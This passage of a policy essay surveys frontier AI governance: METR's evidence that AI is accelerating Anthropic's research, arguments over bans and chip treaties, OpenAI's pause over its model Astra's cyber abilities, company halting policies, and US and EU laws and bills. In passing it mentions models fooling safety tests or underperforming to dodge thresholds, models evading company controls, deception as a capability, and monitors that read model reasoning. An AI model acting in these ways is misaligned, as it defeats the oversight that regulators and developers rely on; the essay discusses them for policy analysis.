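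Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. That is a respectable reason for anyone worried about the pace of AI development, but a company protecting its trade secrets would say the same, and readers of the public version can't tell how much each motive contributed.

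Anthropic's public and private accounts also differed. Its public report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but short of a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher, but that its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. The two accounts don't contradict each other, but a legislator who read only the public one would have been less concerned. Estimates also depend on whether unreleased models are included. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace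 had not changed apart from one jump.

Anthropic has its own early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR later wrote that, on a reading of the company's policy and METR's findings, they had crossed it.

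If METR is roughly right, rules that looked timely when legislators wrote them now lag further behind AI development. A quarterly summary covers as much progress as a half-yearly one used to. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. In those thirteen months or so, Anthropic would make as much progress as it used to make in about two years. This supports giving a regulator the power to act quickly, but it doesn't show what the regulator should do, and faster progress is not in itself a harm.

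### The calls to slow down

Some of the pressure for restraint has come from the companies. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged AI companies to slow down, arguing that their models were doing more and more of the work of creating new ones. According to Brinsa, Amodei listed this concern first.

Unlike a ban, an appeal to the industry leaves each company to decide whether to comply, and the prisoner's dilemma that MacCarthy and Beier described would discourage any of them from going first. In the weeks around Amodei's appeal, Anthropic's models were improving at about double the old pace. That could be hypocrisy, but a company that wants a slower race but is unwilling to lose the present one by stopping alone would do the same. Either way, it is a reason to doubt that voluntary restraint will be enough. Mowshowitz, who regards the situation as grim, pointed out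 that the labs could choose to stop or that others could stop them. In the meantime, he urged Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence, which would at least let legislators see whether the redacted material justified stronger measures.

### Whether stopping is easier than regulating

Some advocates of a ban on advanced AI dispute most people's assumption that a ban is the hardest option and safety rules are a practical compromise. They argue that a government that requires a model to pass a safety test presumably intends to stop the model if it fails. If developers can't yet show that their most advanced models are safe, a strict test would work as a ban anyway, and a lenient one would achieve little.

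They then compare what inspectors would have to do under two kinds of treaty. If the United States and China agreed to continue developing AI only in approved ways, inspectors would have to find the chips and establish what the chips were computing. A developer might break a forbidden task into permitted pieces. The two governments would also have to agree on tests, and each would prefer tests that favour its own models. No existing set of tests can establish that a model will never go rogue, and a developer can design a model to fool a particular test. Negotiations could fail over any of these judgements. If a treaty instead dismantled the supply chain for AI chips, inspectors would need to look only for chips and the factories that make them.

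Advocates also argue that dismantling chip factories would give other countries time to respond, without going to war, if one country broke the agreement. Rebuilding the factories would take years, whereas a country that still had thousands of working chips could be fine-tuning a dangerous model within days.

This is a strong argument about enforcement between rivals, but it establishes less than its conclusion suggests. Its advocates set aside the politics of adopting a ban and ask only how well it would work once in place. Critics reply that this distinction is hard to maintain, since breaking a treaty is as much a political choice as refusing to sign one. The advocates answer that we can imagine any policy being adopted, but must then expect people to respond to it according to their incentives. That is a reasonable way to compare policies on paper, but it leaves out the obstacle Koonin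 thought decisive, that governments would have to give up something they badly want. Someone could also accept that safety rules are harder to enforce than a ban and still prefer them because they would preserve more of the benefits.

The argument is also much weaker inside one country. A domestic regulator doesn't have to agree on tests with a hostile government. It can demand records, question staff under oath and fine a company that lies, so it can routinely make the subtle judgements that could wreck a treaty. Even if stopping development is easier than regulating it between the United States and China, that doesn't mean California should prefer a ban to inspections.

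### What a ban would have to define

A ban on all AI would avoid the question of which models are safe, but few advocates of a ban want to forbid all AI. They usually want to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities at nearly every intellectual task. Regulators would then have to judge which models would be superintelligent instead of which are safe. Nobody can measure that before a model is trained, and once a superintelligent model has been trained, the ban has failed.

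Advocates answer by proposing a limit well below the point of danger. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, published a draft treaty. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and track AI chips to verify compliance. Inspectors would not have to decide whether a model was superintelligent. The cap is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Training the imaginary model with 500 billion parameters would take 90 times the permitted computation, and even Koonin's example of a modest model, trained on rented chips, would take about 13 times.

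A fixed cap on training compute doesn't remove the problem entirely, because researchers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same computation, so the cap would gradually allow more capable models. The MIRI draft therefore also restricts research that advances towards superintelligence, and somebody would have to decide which research that is. A method that reduces the computation needed for training could serve a hospital's small model as well as a laboratory's enormous one. If METR is right that growth in training compute doesn't explain the recent acceleration, a cap would slow progress without freezing it. An agreement that allowed existing models to run but banned further training would also leave room for progress, because existing models could help to design better tools and better ways of combining them. Regulators would also have to answer Lorica's question about what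 counts as AI-driven self-improvement at frontier companies. Almost every programmer at these companies now uses AI, so a rule against using it in AI research would need to separate help with routine code from help that matters.

Dismantling the chip supply chain would avoid most of these definitions, since an inspector can recognise a chip factory without having to define intelligence. But bans that are easier to monitor tend to restrict more ordinary computing, and this one would be far more disruptive than a cap on training. A cap would leave today's models in use, as the MIRI draft intends, whereas removing the chips would eventually take away existing services as well.

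Advocates accept that delay has drawbacks, but their main answer is that it would only postpone most benefits of advanced AI, whereas a catastrophe that killed everyone or left a machine in control could not be undone. They add that the benefits of a more permissive agreement count only if the agreement would hold. The first argument is persuasive for humanity as a whole, but much less so for someone with an illness that a later model might have helped to cure, who may die during a ten-year delay. Faster AI research could also strengthen defences against some of the dangers it creates, though nobody knows whether defence would gain more than attack. The case for delay therefore depends heavily on how likely the catastrophe is. METR judged the risk from Anthropic's July models to be low, which offers some reassurance about those models, but little about their successors if progress continues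 at twice the old pace.

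## The case for building evaluations and reporting first

The case for delaying AI development depends on how likely a catastrophe is, which governments are poorly equipped to estimate. If a legislature now gave regulators the power to stop training, they would have to guess when to use it. People who favor building evaluations and reporting first therefore want to set up these parts of a control system now and decide later how much power regulators should have.

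In the July 2025 essay *A Moving Target*, Leicht used the EU's AI Act as a warning about writing detailed rules too early. The Act's drafters began with rules for finished applications, then added thresholds for general-purpose models at the last minute, when those models came to dominate the field. Soon afterwards, developers started getting better results from inference-time compute, which training-compute thresholds don't count, and officials had to adjust again through a code of practice. Leicht did not know what comprehensive law to recommend and suspected many other specialists didn't either. But reporting duties, whistleblower protection and outside evaluations seemed to Leicht worth having whatever direction the technology took.

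### From company promises to legal powers

The idea goes back to *Frontier AI Regulation*, the white paper that Howard was answering in 2023. In it, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers can't reliably prevent misuse of a released model, and that models spread quickly once they exist. They proposed registration and reporting so that regulators could see what developers were doing, a process for setting safety standards, and some means of enforcement, which might include licences to deploy frontier models and "potentially" to develop them. They admitted that their definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for a law. In a summary of the paper, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager left open whether licensing was feasible yet, and asked what policymakers should do in the meantime to "prepare and pave the way".

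Together with later proposals, this amounts to a strategy with a rough order. Companies first write safety policies that name the abilities they consider dangerous and how they will test for them, which gives governments terms to use and a first draft of the thresholds. Companies then report to government what they are training and when, so outside evaluators know what to prepare for and how many people they need. The evaluators test models from several developers, which lets them train staff, improve their methods and collect results that others can compare. Those results help governments and companies agree on danger levels precise enough to put in a statute. When a legislature then gives a regulator the power to delay or stop development, the regulator has a definition to apply, people who can apply it, and earlier cases to cite.

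In practice, governments have not strictly followed this order. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that company policies served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU long before anyone agreed on danger levels. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice promise to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Companies have also started to change their documents to comply with these rules. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate framework explaining how its safety practices match the Californian and European requirements.

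### One commitment, step by step

The strategy relies heavily on if-then commitments, which are promises to take specific measures, or stop, if a model shows a specified ability. Holden Karnofsky made the case for them in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, and later led the rewriting of Anthropic's safety policy. They are appealing because people who disagree about when or whether a dangerous ability will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does. Until then, the commitment requires little beyond testing.

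OpenAI had to act on one in August 2026. Its *Preparedness Framework*, first published in 2023, sorts dangerous abilities into two levels. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, even if the company never plans to release it.

For cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, without human guidance, it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

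According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then tested its new model Astra on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which models write attacks using known flaws, and Astra scored 100 percent. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious, more recent flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did far better on this test than OpenAI's previous model, and it also found and used two previously unreported flaws. Experts also tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it built working attacks on both.

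The framework's halting condition requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. On 7 August, before the testing was complete, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and limited network access, and let other work continue. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

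The new safeguards included automated monitors that read the model's reasoning and actions. If a monitor detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they should pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computation used by the monitored activity.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September it confirmed the Critical rating and declared the safeguards sufficient for release. The model came out that month.

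This is better evidence for if-then commitments than their critics might expect. OpenAI declared a threshold that it had commercial reasons not to declare, acted on suspicion before it had proof, and accepted delays to its research. But the commitment was only part of the reason for the slowdown, since OpenAI also cited the Hugging Face attack, which had happened only weeks before. OpenAI had also defined the dangerous ability, run the tests, set the safeguards and judged them good enough itself. Under the framework, its chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. Outside evaluators and regulators would mainly add a check on those judgements.

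### Which companies still promise to stop

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) compared the policies of twelve companies. Eight had some condition for halting development. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions for halting deployment but not development, and Cohere had neither. The eight promises differed widely, and Anthropic has since rewritten its own. The table gives Anthropic's position from July 2026 and the others as METR recorded them.

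| Company | When it would halt or delay development |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | If it has a clear lead, or if all close rivals have strong safety measures, and it can't yet show that catastrophic risk is contained or match those rivals |
| OpenAI | If a model reaches the Critical level and the company has not specified adequate safeguards |
| Meta | If a model would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario and the company can't mitigate the risk |
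| Microsoft | If it finds a risk it can't sufficiently mitigate |
| G42 (United Arab Emirates) | If it can't reach the level of security the model requires |
| Magic (a coding start-up) | If its tests for dangerous abilities are not ready in time, or in the worst case if a model passes a "red line" |
| Google DeepMind | No explicit promise to halt, but examples of when risk is acceptable for further development |
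| NVIDIA | Refers to ways of pausing "when necessary", without a specific trigger |

Anthropic's change matters most because the company published the first of these policies, in 2023, and many others used it as a model. Until February 2026, the policy committed Anthropic to pause training if it lacked the security that a model's abilities required. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem, much like the prisoner's dilemma that MacCarthy and Beier described, and adds that a careful developer that paused alone would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore turned its more demanding measures into recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone.

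It still promises to delay development in the two situations in the table. But in the situation that people worry about most, where Anthropic is level with a competitor that has poor safety measures, it promises only to "strongly consider" a pause. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, but any company is free to do that.

The old promise was weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund point to an escape clause in a footnote, which at first covered only an extreme emergency. The 2024 version also let Anthropic loosen its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. OpenAI has a similar clause. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) quotes the company as saying it might do so if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it would first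 have to acknowledge the change publicly and keep its own protections stronger than the competitor's.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some no longer put any value on safety promises from AI companies. Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first, but came to think that openly admitting a constraint was better than leaving in place a promise the company would not honour. They also thought the old arrangement was flawed because it gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold if doing so would trigger a very expensive pause.

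OpenAI's promise may also change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its framework because models were reaching thresholds it had mostly drawn up in 2023. The rewrite could make the halting condition stricter or looser, but OpenAI would decide alone, when the condition had begun to work against its interests.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both made their restraint depend partly on what rivals do, which makes it hard to argue that company policies could be enough. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that, without regulation, no company could slow down alone. Williams and Freund drew the obvious conclusion that, by its own logic, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for binding rules.

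### What governments could learn before a model exists

In *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, Belfield (2025) proposed that companies disclose their plans before a frontier training run starts. They would give the expected start and end dates, the amount of computation, a description of the data, and the location and owner of the computing cluster. They would also predict how capable the model would be, say whether it might approach a danger threshold, and explain how they would watch for surprises during training. They would say who would test the model and how many weeks the testers would have.

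Much of the value comes from comparing the answers. Training time, computation, the amount of data and predicted ability should be roughly consistent, so officials can ask about any figure that isn't. A government testing institute could have staff ready when training ended. Belfield gives the example of a dataset rich in biological sequences, which would give evaluators a reason to look for abilities relevant to biological weapons.

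Belfield considered three objections to reporting. It might burden companies, but a firm planning a training run on this scale already has the information, and writing it down would cost very little compared with the run. Release dates and costs are commercially sensitive, but companies could give them to their home government and not to the public. Publishing a cluster's location might help an attacker, but the largest clusters are increasingly hard to hide, and their power supplies are often visible in satellite pictures. These replies are mostly convincing, but confidential disclosure could leave one government office holding the security plans of every frontier developer, which would make it an attractive target for spies.

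### Evaluators without a veto

The United States took a step towards routine outside testing on 5 May 2026, when the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026), the agreements provide for government evaluation before and after release, and for joint research. The work includes attempts to bypass a model's safety systems. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and earlier work with Anthropic and OpenAI had exposed weaknesses that the companies later fixed. In June an executive order called for a wider voluntary framework for giving the government early access to models.

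The UK AI Security Institute does similar work and, like CAISI under these agreements, can test a model but can't forbid its release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes the institute's evaluations of Astra's alignment and of how well people can monitor the model, as well as tests by the outside evaluator Apollo Research. Even an imperfect testing programme gives civil servants experience with unreleased models that they could hardly get any other way.

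Private evaluators are also moving closer to AI development. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, in which assessors work on the company's premises. The pilot includes cooling-off periods and procedures for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing findings. A public inspectorate would need similar procedures. It would also need a right of entry, whereas these assessors are there at OpenAI's invitation.

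### The difficulty of agreeing on danger levels

Nine of the twelve policies METR compared used thresholds based on a model's abilities, most often its ability to help make biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or automate AI research. The thresholds cover similar abilities, but their details differ too much for them to be a shared standard. For biological weapons, OpenAI's High level measured how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind's threshold measured how much expected harm a model adds compared with a world without generative AI. The same test result could put a model above one threshold and below the other.

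Some companies have not settled on their own definitions. Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and had revised it four times by July 2026. The threshold now depends partly on whether overall progress in AI has doubled, or is likely to double, because of automation. Anthropic concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". The company also removed references to cyber operations from its policy in February 2026, and six months later OpenAI stopped part of its training because of a model's cyber ability.

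This history supports the argument for waiting before writing thresholds into a statute, because a legislature could not have kept up with the revisions. It is also a problem for the view that companies should draft the thresholds, because Anthropic was revising one that its own models were approaching, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether a new definition is better or just more convenient for the company.

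Leicht thought that if-then laws would face the same dilemma. A condition such as an expert panel's judgement leaves companies unsure when the law will apply, while an exact score gives them a reason to train a model towards the test, or to make it underperform so that the law doesn't apply. An exact threshold that anyone can check may also be lenient. METR's comparison quotes xAI's criterion for releasing a model, which requires only that the model be dishonest less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK.

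Leicht's political objection was that legislators get little credit for a law that has no effect until some future test result triggers it. That was probably truer in 2025 than it is now. Astra reached OpenAI's highest cyber level thirteen months after the essay appeared, so a well-chosen condition might be met while the legislators who voted for it are still in office.

### A road to licensing, or a reason to wait

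Supporters of this approach disagree about what it should lead to. Anderljung and colleagues were open about the possibility of licensing. Some advocates of compulsory safety audits go further and value them partly because the same auditors and standards could support a pause if later evidence justified one. Carvao, by contrast, wants narrow, fast evaluations for cyber and biological risks, and warns that without firm limits a safety review "can drift into a licensing regime". Belfield's case for disclosure rests on preparation and accountability, and would hold even if no government ever stopped a training run. Leicht favours transparency now but is unsure what should follow.

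Opponents of licensing are therefore right that some of the people building evaluations and reporting want them to lead to licensing. They also worry about delay. Carvao quotes Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, who warned that oversight before release could make innovation "move at the speed of Washington, not Silicon Valley". IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, accepted reviews if they took days or weeks. Carvao also sees a resemblance to China, where providers of certain public AI services must undergo security assessments and register their algorithms, within a system that also controls political content.

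Carvao answers that Congress should write the limits into law. A statute could define the small class of models that need evaluation, list the risks to examine, set deadlines, protect trade secrets and provide for appeals. A later Congress could still require licences, and having trained evaluators would make that easier. But a government without evaluators can also impose restrictions, especially after an accident, and clumsy emergency measures are at least as worrying as clumsy licensing. Belfield warned that officials who learn about powerful models only from company announcements may overreact.

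Supporters of a ban object that a testing programme makes continued development look supervised when nobody has the power to stop it, and that each model that passes makes the next one easier to accept. Companies keep training while governments agree on definitions, and if METR is right about Anthropic's pace, each year of delay now allows more progress than it used to. Anthropic's retreat adds to the worry, because the company promises were supposed to hold until governments were ready to replace them.

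The usual reply is that a ban would need most of the same systems. Inspectors enforcing a cap on training would have to know who owned the large clusters and what was running on them, which is much of what Belfield wants companies to report. This answers the objection that the work is wasted but leaves the objection that it is slow. The lack of a mature science of testing also doesn't settle how long to wait. Advocates of compulsory audits point out that aviation and medicine had immature safety science when their regulators began setting standards, and that the standards pushed companies to produce better evidence. They would give a regulator the power to block releases by the largest developers now and have it improve the tests over time.

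That would still leave training and internal use unregulated. A legislature could cover them before settling every definition by setting a date for each step. For instance, it could require notice of training runs immediately and independent evaluation within a year, and give a regulator a temporary power to delay development. The power would lapse unless legislators renewed it. Opponents of licensing would be guaranteed a vote before the power became permanent, and supporters of a ban would get something stronger than a promise that companies can rewrite.

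## Which development rules legislatures have passed and rejected

Almost all the rules on AI development that legislatures have passed require companies to disclose information, write safety plans or protect their models from theft. None of the laws below requires a company to get permission before training. A governor vetoed one of the measures that would go further, and the others were still waiting for a vote in the US Congress in early December 2026.

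| Measure | Date | Stage it reaches | Strongest power | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's interim measures on generative AI | 2023 | Training data, public release | Security assessments for certain public services | In force |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | 2024 | Training, security, release | Fines, and withdrawal of a model from the market | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
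| California SB 1047 | 2024 | Preparations for training, internal use, release | Prohibition on using or releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Legislature passed it, governor vetoed it |
| California SB 53 | 2025 | Training, internal use, release | Fines | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 2025 | Training, internal use, release | Fines | Takes effect January 2027 |
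| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | Internal use, release | Fines and yearly outside audits | Takes effect January 2027, audits from 2028 |
| Great American AI Act | June 2026 | Internal use, release | Daily fines; three-year bar on state development laws | Draft, which the FRONTIER Act replaced |
| FRONTIER Act | July 2026, revised November | Development, internal use, release | Temporary orders to suspend development | In committee; revision pending |
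| AI kill switch bill | July 2026 | Models in operation | Shutdown orders | Introduced |
| Senate negotiators' draft | September 2026 | Design, release | Power to block a release | Under negotiation |
| Sanders-Casar bill | September 2026 | Development, release | Ban on superintelligence, pause on advanced AI | Proposed |
| SAFE AI Act | November 2026 | Development, internal use, release | Limits on the growth of capabilities | Discussion draft |
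| MONITOR Act | December 2026 | Release | Licence before release | Introduced |

### What the laws in force require before release

Among these laws, the EU's AI Act has the most demanding development duties. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may arise from a model's development, sale or use. They must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Developers whose models were already on the European market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can also make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but this power concerns models on the market.

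The Act has a broad exemption for research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market or into service. This is separate from the exemption for purely scientific systems that Kwon and Casper discussed. Read alone, it would cancel most of the development duties. It can be reconciled with those duties when a company later releases the model in Europe, because the company must then have managed the risks from the start of pretraining. A company that never releases the model has a good argument that most of the duties don't apply. The EU has therefore regulated development mainly as the early part of making a product.

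Several clauses of California's SB 53 apply to development. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company protects the parameters of unreleased models and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model will evade the company's controls. The developer must also send the state summaries of the risk from internal use and report critical safety incidents, which can happen before release. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but no official can use the law to order a company to stop training.

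New York's RAISE Act has similar duties and limits. Illinois went further on verification with SB 315, which requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Disclosure to the state and protection for whistleblowers begin in January 2027, and the framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

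The Illinois audits check only whether a company has followed its own framework, as NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) explains. A company that promised very little could pass. xAI's lenient honesty criterion, for example, would be easy to audit, but the state would learn little about safety from the result. An audit would still catch a company that had ignored its own promises, whereas California and New York rely largely on state investigators and whistleblowers to find such violations. How the states carry out these laws will matter almost as much as the text, and Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's choices to influence AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad.

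China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, exempt companies that develop the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China. A company that does offer it must use data from lawful sources and respect intellectual property when training its models. Together with the security assessments and algorithm registration that Carvao described, the measures give the state a great deal of power over what the public can use, but they do little to stop a laboratory from training a model for itself.

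### The veto of SB 1047

California's SB 1047 is the clearest case of a strong rule on frontier models that reached a final decision. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over 100 million dollars to train. Before training began, a developer would have had to secure the model against theft, build in a way to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol. After training, the developer could test the model, but could not release it or use it for anything else, even internally, if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm included mass casualties from chemical or biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused at least 500 million dollars in damage. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year. The bill did not require a licence for training or cap computation.

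Both houses of California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill chose models by cost and size, which "could give the public a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. Another of his complaints is close to the argument for regulating use. He said the bill ignored whether a company deployed a system in a high-risk setting or used it with sensitive data, and would have applied strict standards even to basic functions if a large model performed them.

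But a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which had the same sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, and the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. If size was the decisive objection, it should have counted against SB 53 as well. The newer bill left out the shutdown requirement, the compulsory audits and the ban on risky use and release. Newsom's two decisions are consistent only if the strength of the duties mattered, since a badly chosen threshold does less damage when crossing it only means publishing a safety plan.

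The comparison isn't perfect, because between the two bills Newsom commissioned an expert report, which recommended more transparency, and the companies changed their positions. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, and Anthropic gave it only lukewarm support after amendments, but Anthropic endorsed SB 53. The softer text probably explains some of that change, but another year of progress in AI might too.

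New York's experience was similar. The version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred a large developer from releasing a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought the law close to California's. They removed this prohibition, which was the bill's most demanding deployment rule, but kept the milder duties on internal use.

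A milder development rule passed easily in Illinois once one of the main companies it would bind had agreed to it. Varona (2026) reports in *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate* that the House approved SB 315 unanimously, and the website anintent, citing NBC News, puts the Senate vote at 52 to 5. According to da Costa in *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*, OpenAI supported the bill and industry trade groups opposed it.

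### The bills before Congress

Congress had passed no law on frontier development by early December 2026, but the proposals had grown much stronger in the previous six months. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which resembled the state laws. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would require large developers to publish frameworks covering catastrophic risk, internal use and the security of unreleased models, with penalties of up to a million dollars a day for violations.

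Obernolte and Trahan introduced a stronger version in July as the FRONTIER Act. The bill has three tiers of developer (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). The lowest includes anyone who has begun training a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The highest covers companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. These companies would hire a licensed private verifier, with access to unredacted records at any time, to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk.

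If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Disobeying an order could lead to penalties of $10 million a day, and wilful violations would be crimes.

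That development rule is far-reaching, but it covers only catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. An exact repeat of the Hugging Face attack would probably not qualify on the damage alone, though officials might argue that it revealed a greater danger. The section would also be the only way federal officials could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophe, so it would limit the executive branch as well as the companies.

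Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the kill switch bill days after the attack. Much like SB 1047, it would require that the most powerful models can be shut down. It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to use the switch in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) gives penalties of up to 2 million dollars a day for lacking a switch and 20 million for disobeying an order. The bill leaves a federal cybersecurity agency to decide which models and incidents count, so whether it would cover a model still in testing depends on rules that have not been written.

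In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would regulate both development and deployment. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters account from people close to the talks. Developers would have to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of certain unsafe models. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government should have or who should run the tests, and they had published no text by mid-September.

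Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the strongest measure, a bill that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, companies would submit plans before development and get final approval before public release. According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the ban also covers systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to deceive people, modify their own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI. But current models can deceive people, so if regulators read the precursor clause literally, it could cover products already on sale. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, did not endorse the ban, though it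 praised the sponsors.

The SAFE AI Act aims to make the power to slow AI development part of a permanent system of supervision. Its sponsors are Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), released with the outline on 19 November, describes plans for safety frameworks, outside checks, civil penalties and emergency authority over dangerous models. The draft text followed on 2 December, according to a Targeted News Service notice.

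Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider this bill the strongest of the serious ones. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use and before release. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, could impose "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or limits on development inputs, which could include a cap on training compute. It could also require a specified level of human oversight, and Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Most of the measures would not apply for 18 months, but the emergency power would take effect almost immediately.

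Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. This would give a legal basis to something close to what the administration already does by executive action. It would create a full licensing system, but companies would need a licence only to release a model, not to train it or use it internally.

Senators had already proposed this kind of federal oversight in the previous U.S. Congress, in a bill to create an AI Safety Review Office with authority over frontier models, advanced chips and cloud computing. That bill lapsed. In 2026, by contrast, there are more competing bills, and some of their Republican supporters accept government power over development. The *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* from Sen. Blackburn's office describes another Republican proposal, with a duty of care that applies to the design and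 development of AI as well as its operation.

### Which government gets to regulate development

Federal negotiators have argued at least as much about preemption, in which federal law displaces state laws, as about the federal rules themselves. The Great American AI Act would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, but let them regulate use and deployment. It would have displaced the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, and a California law that makes developers summarise their training data. State laws on companion chatbots, for example, would have survived, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*.

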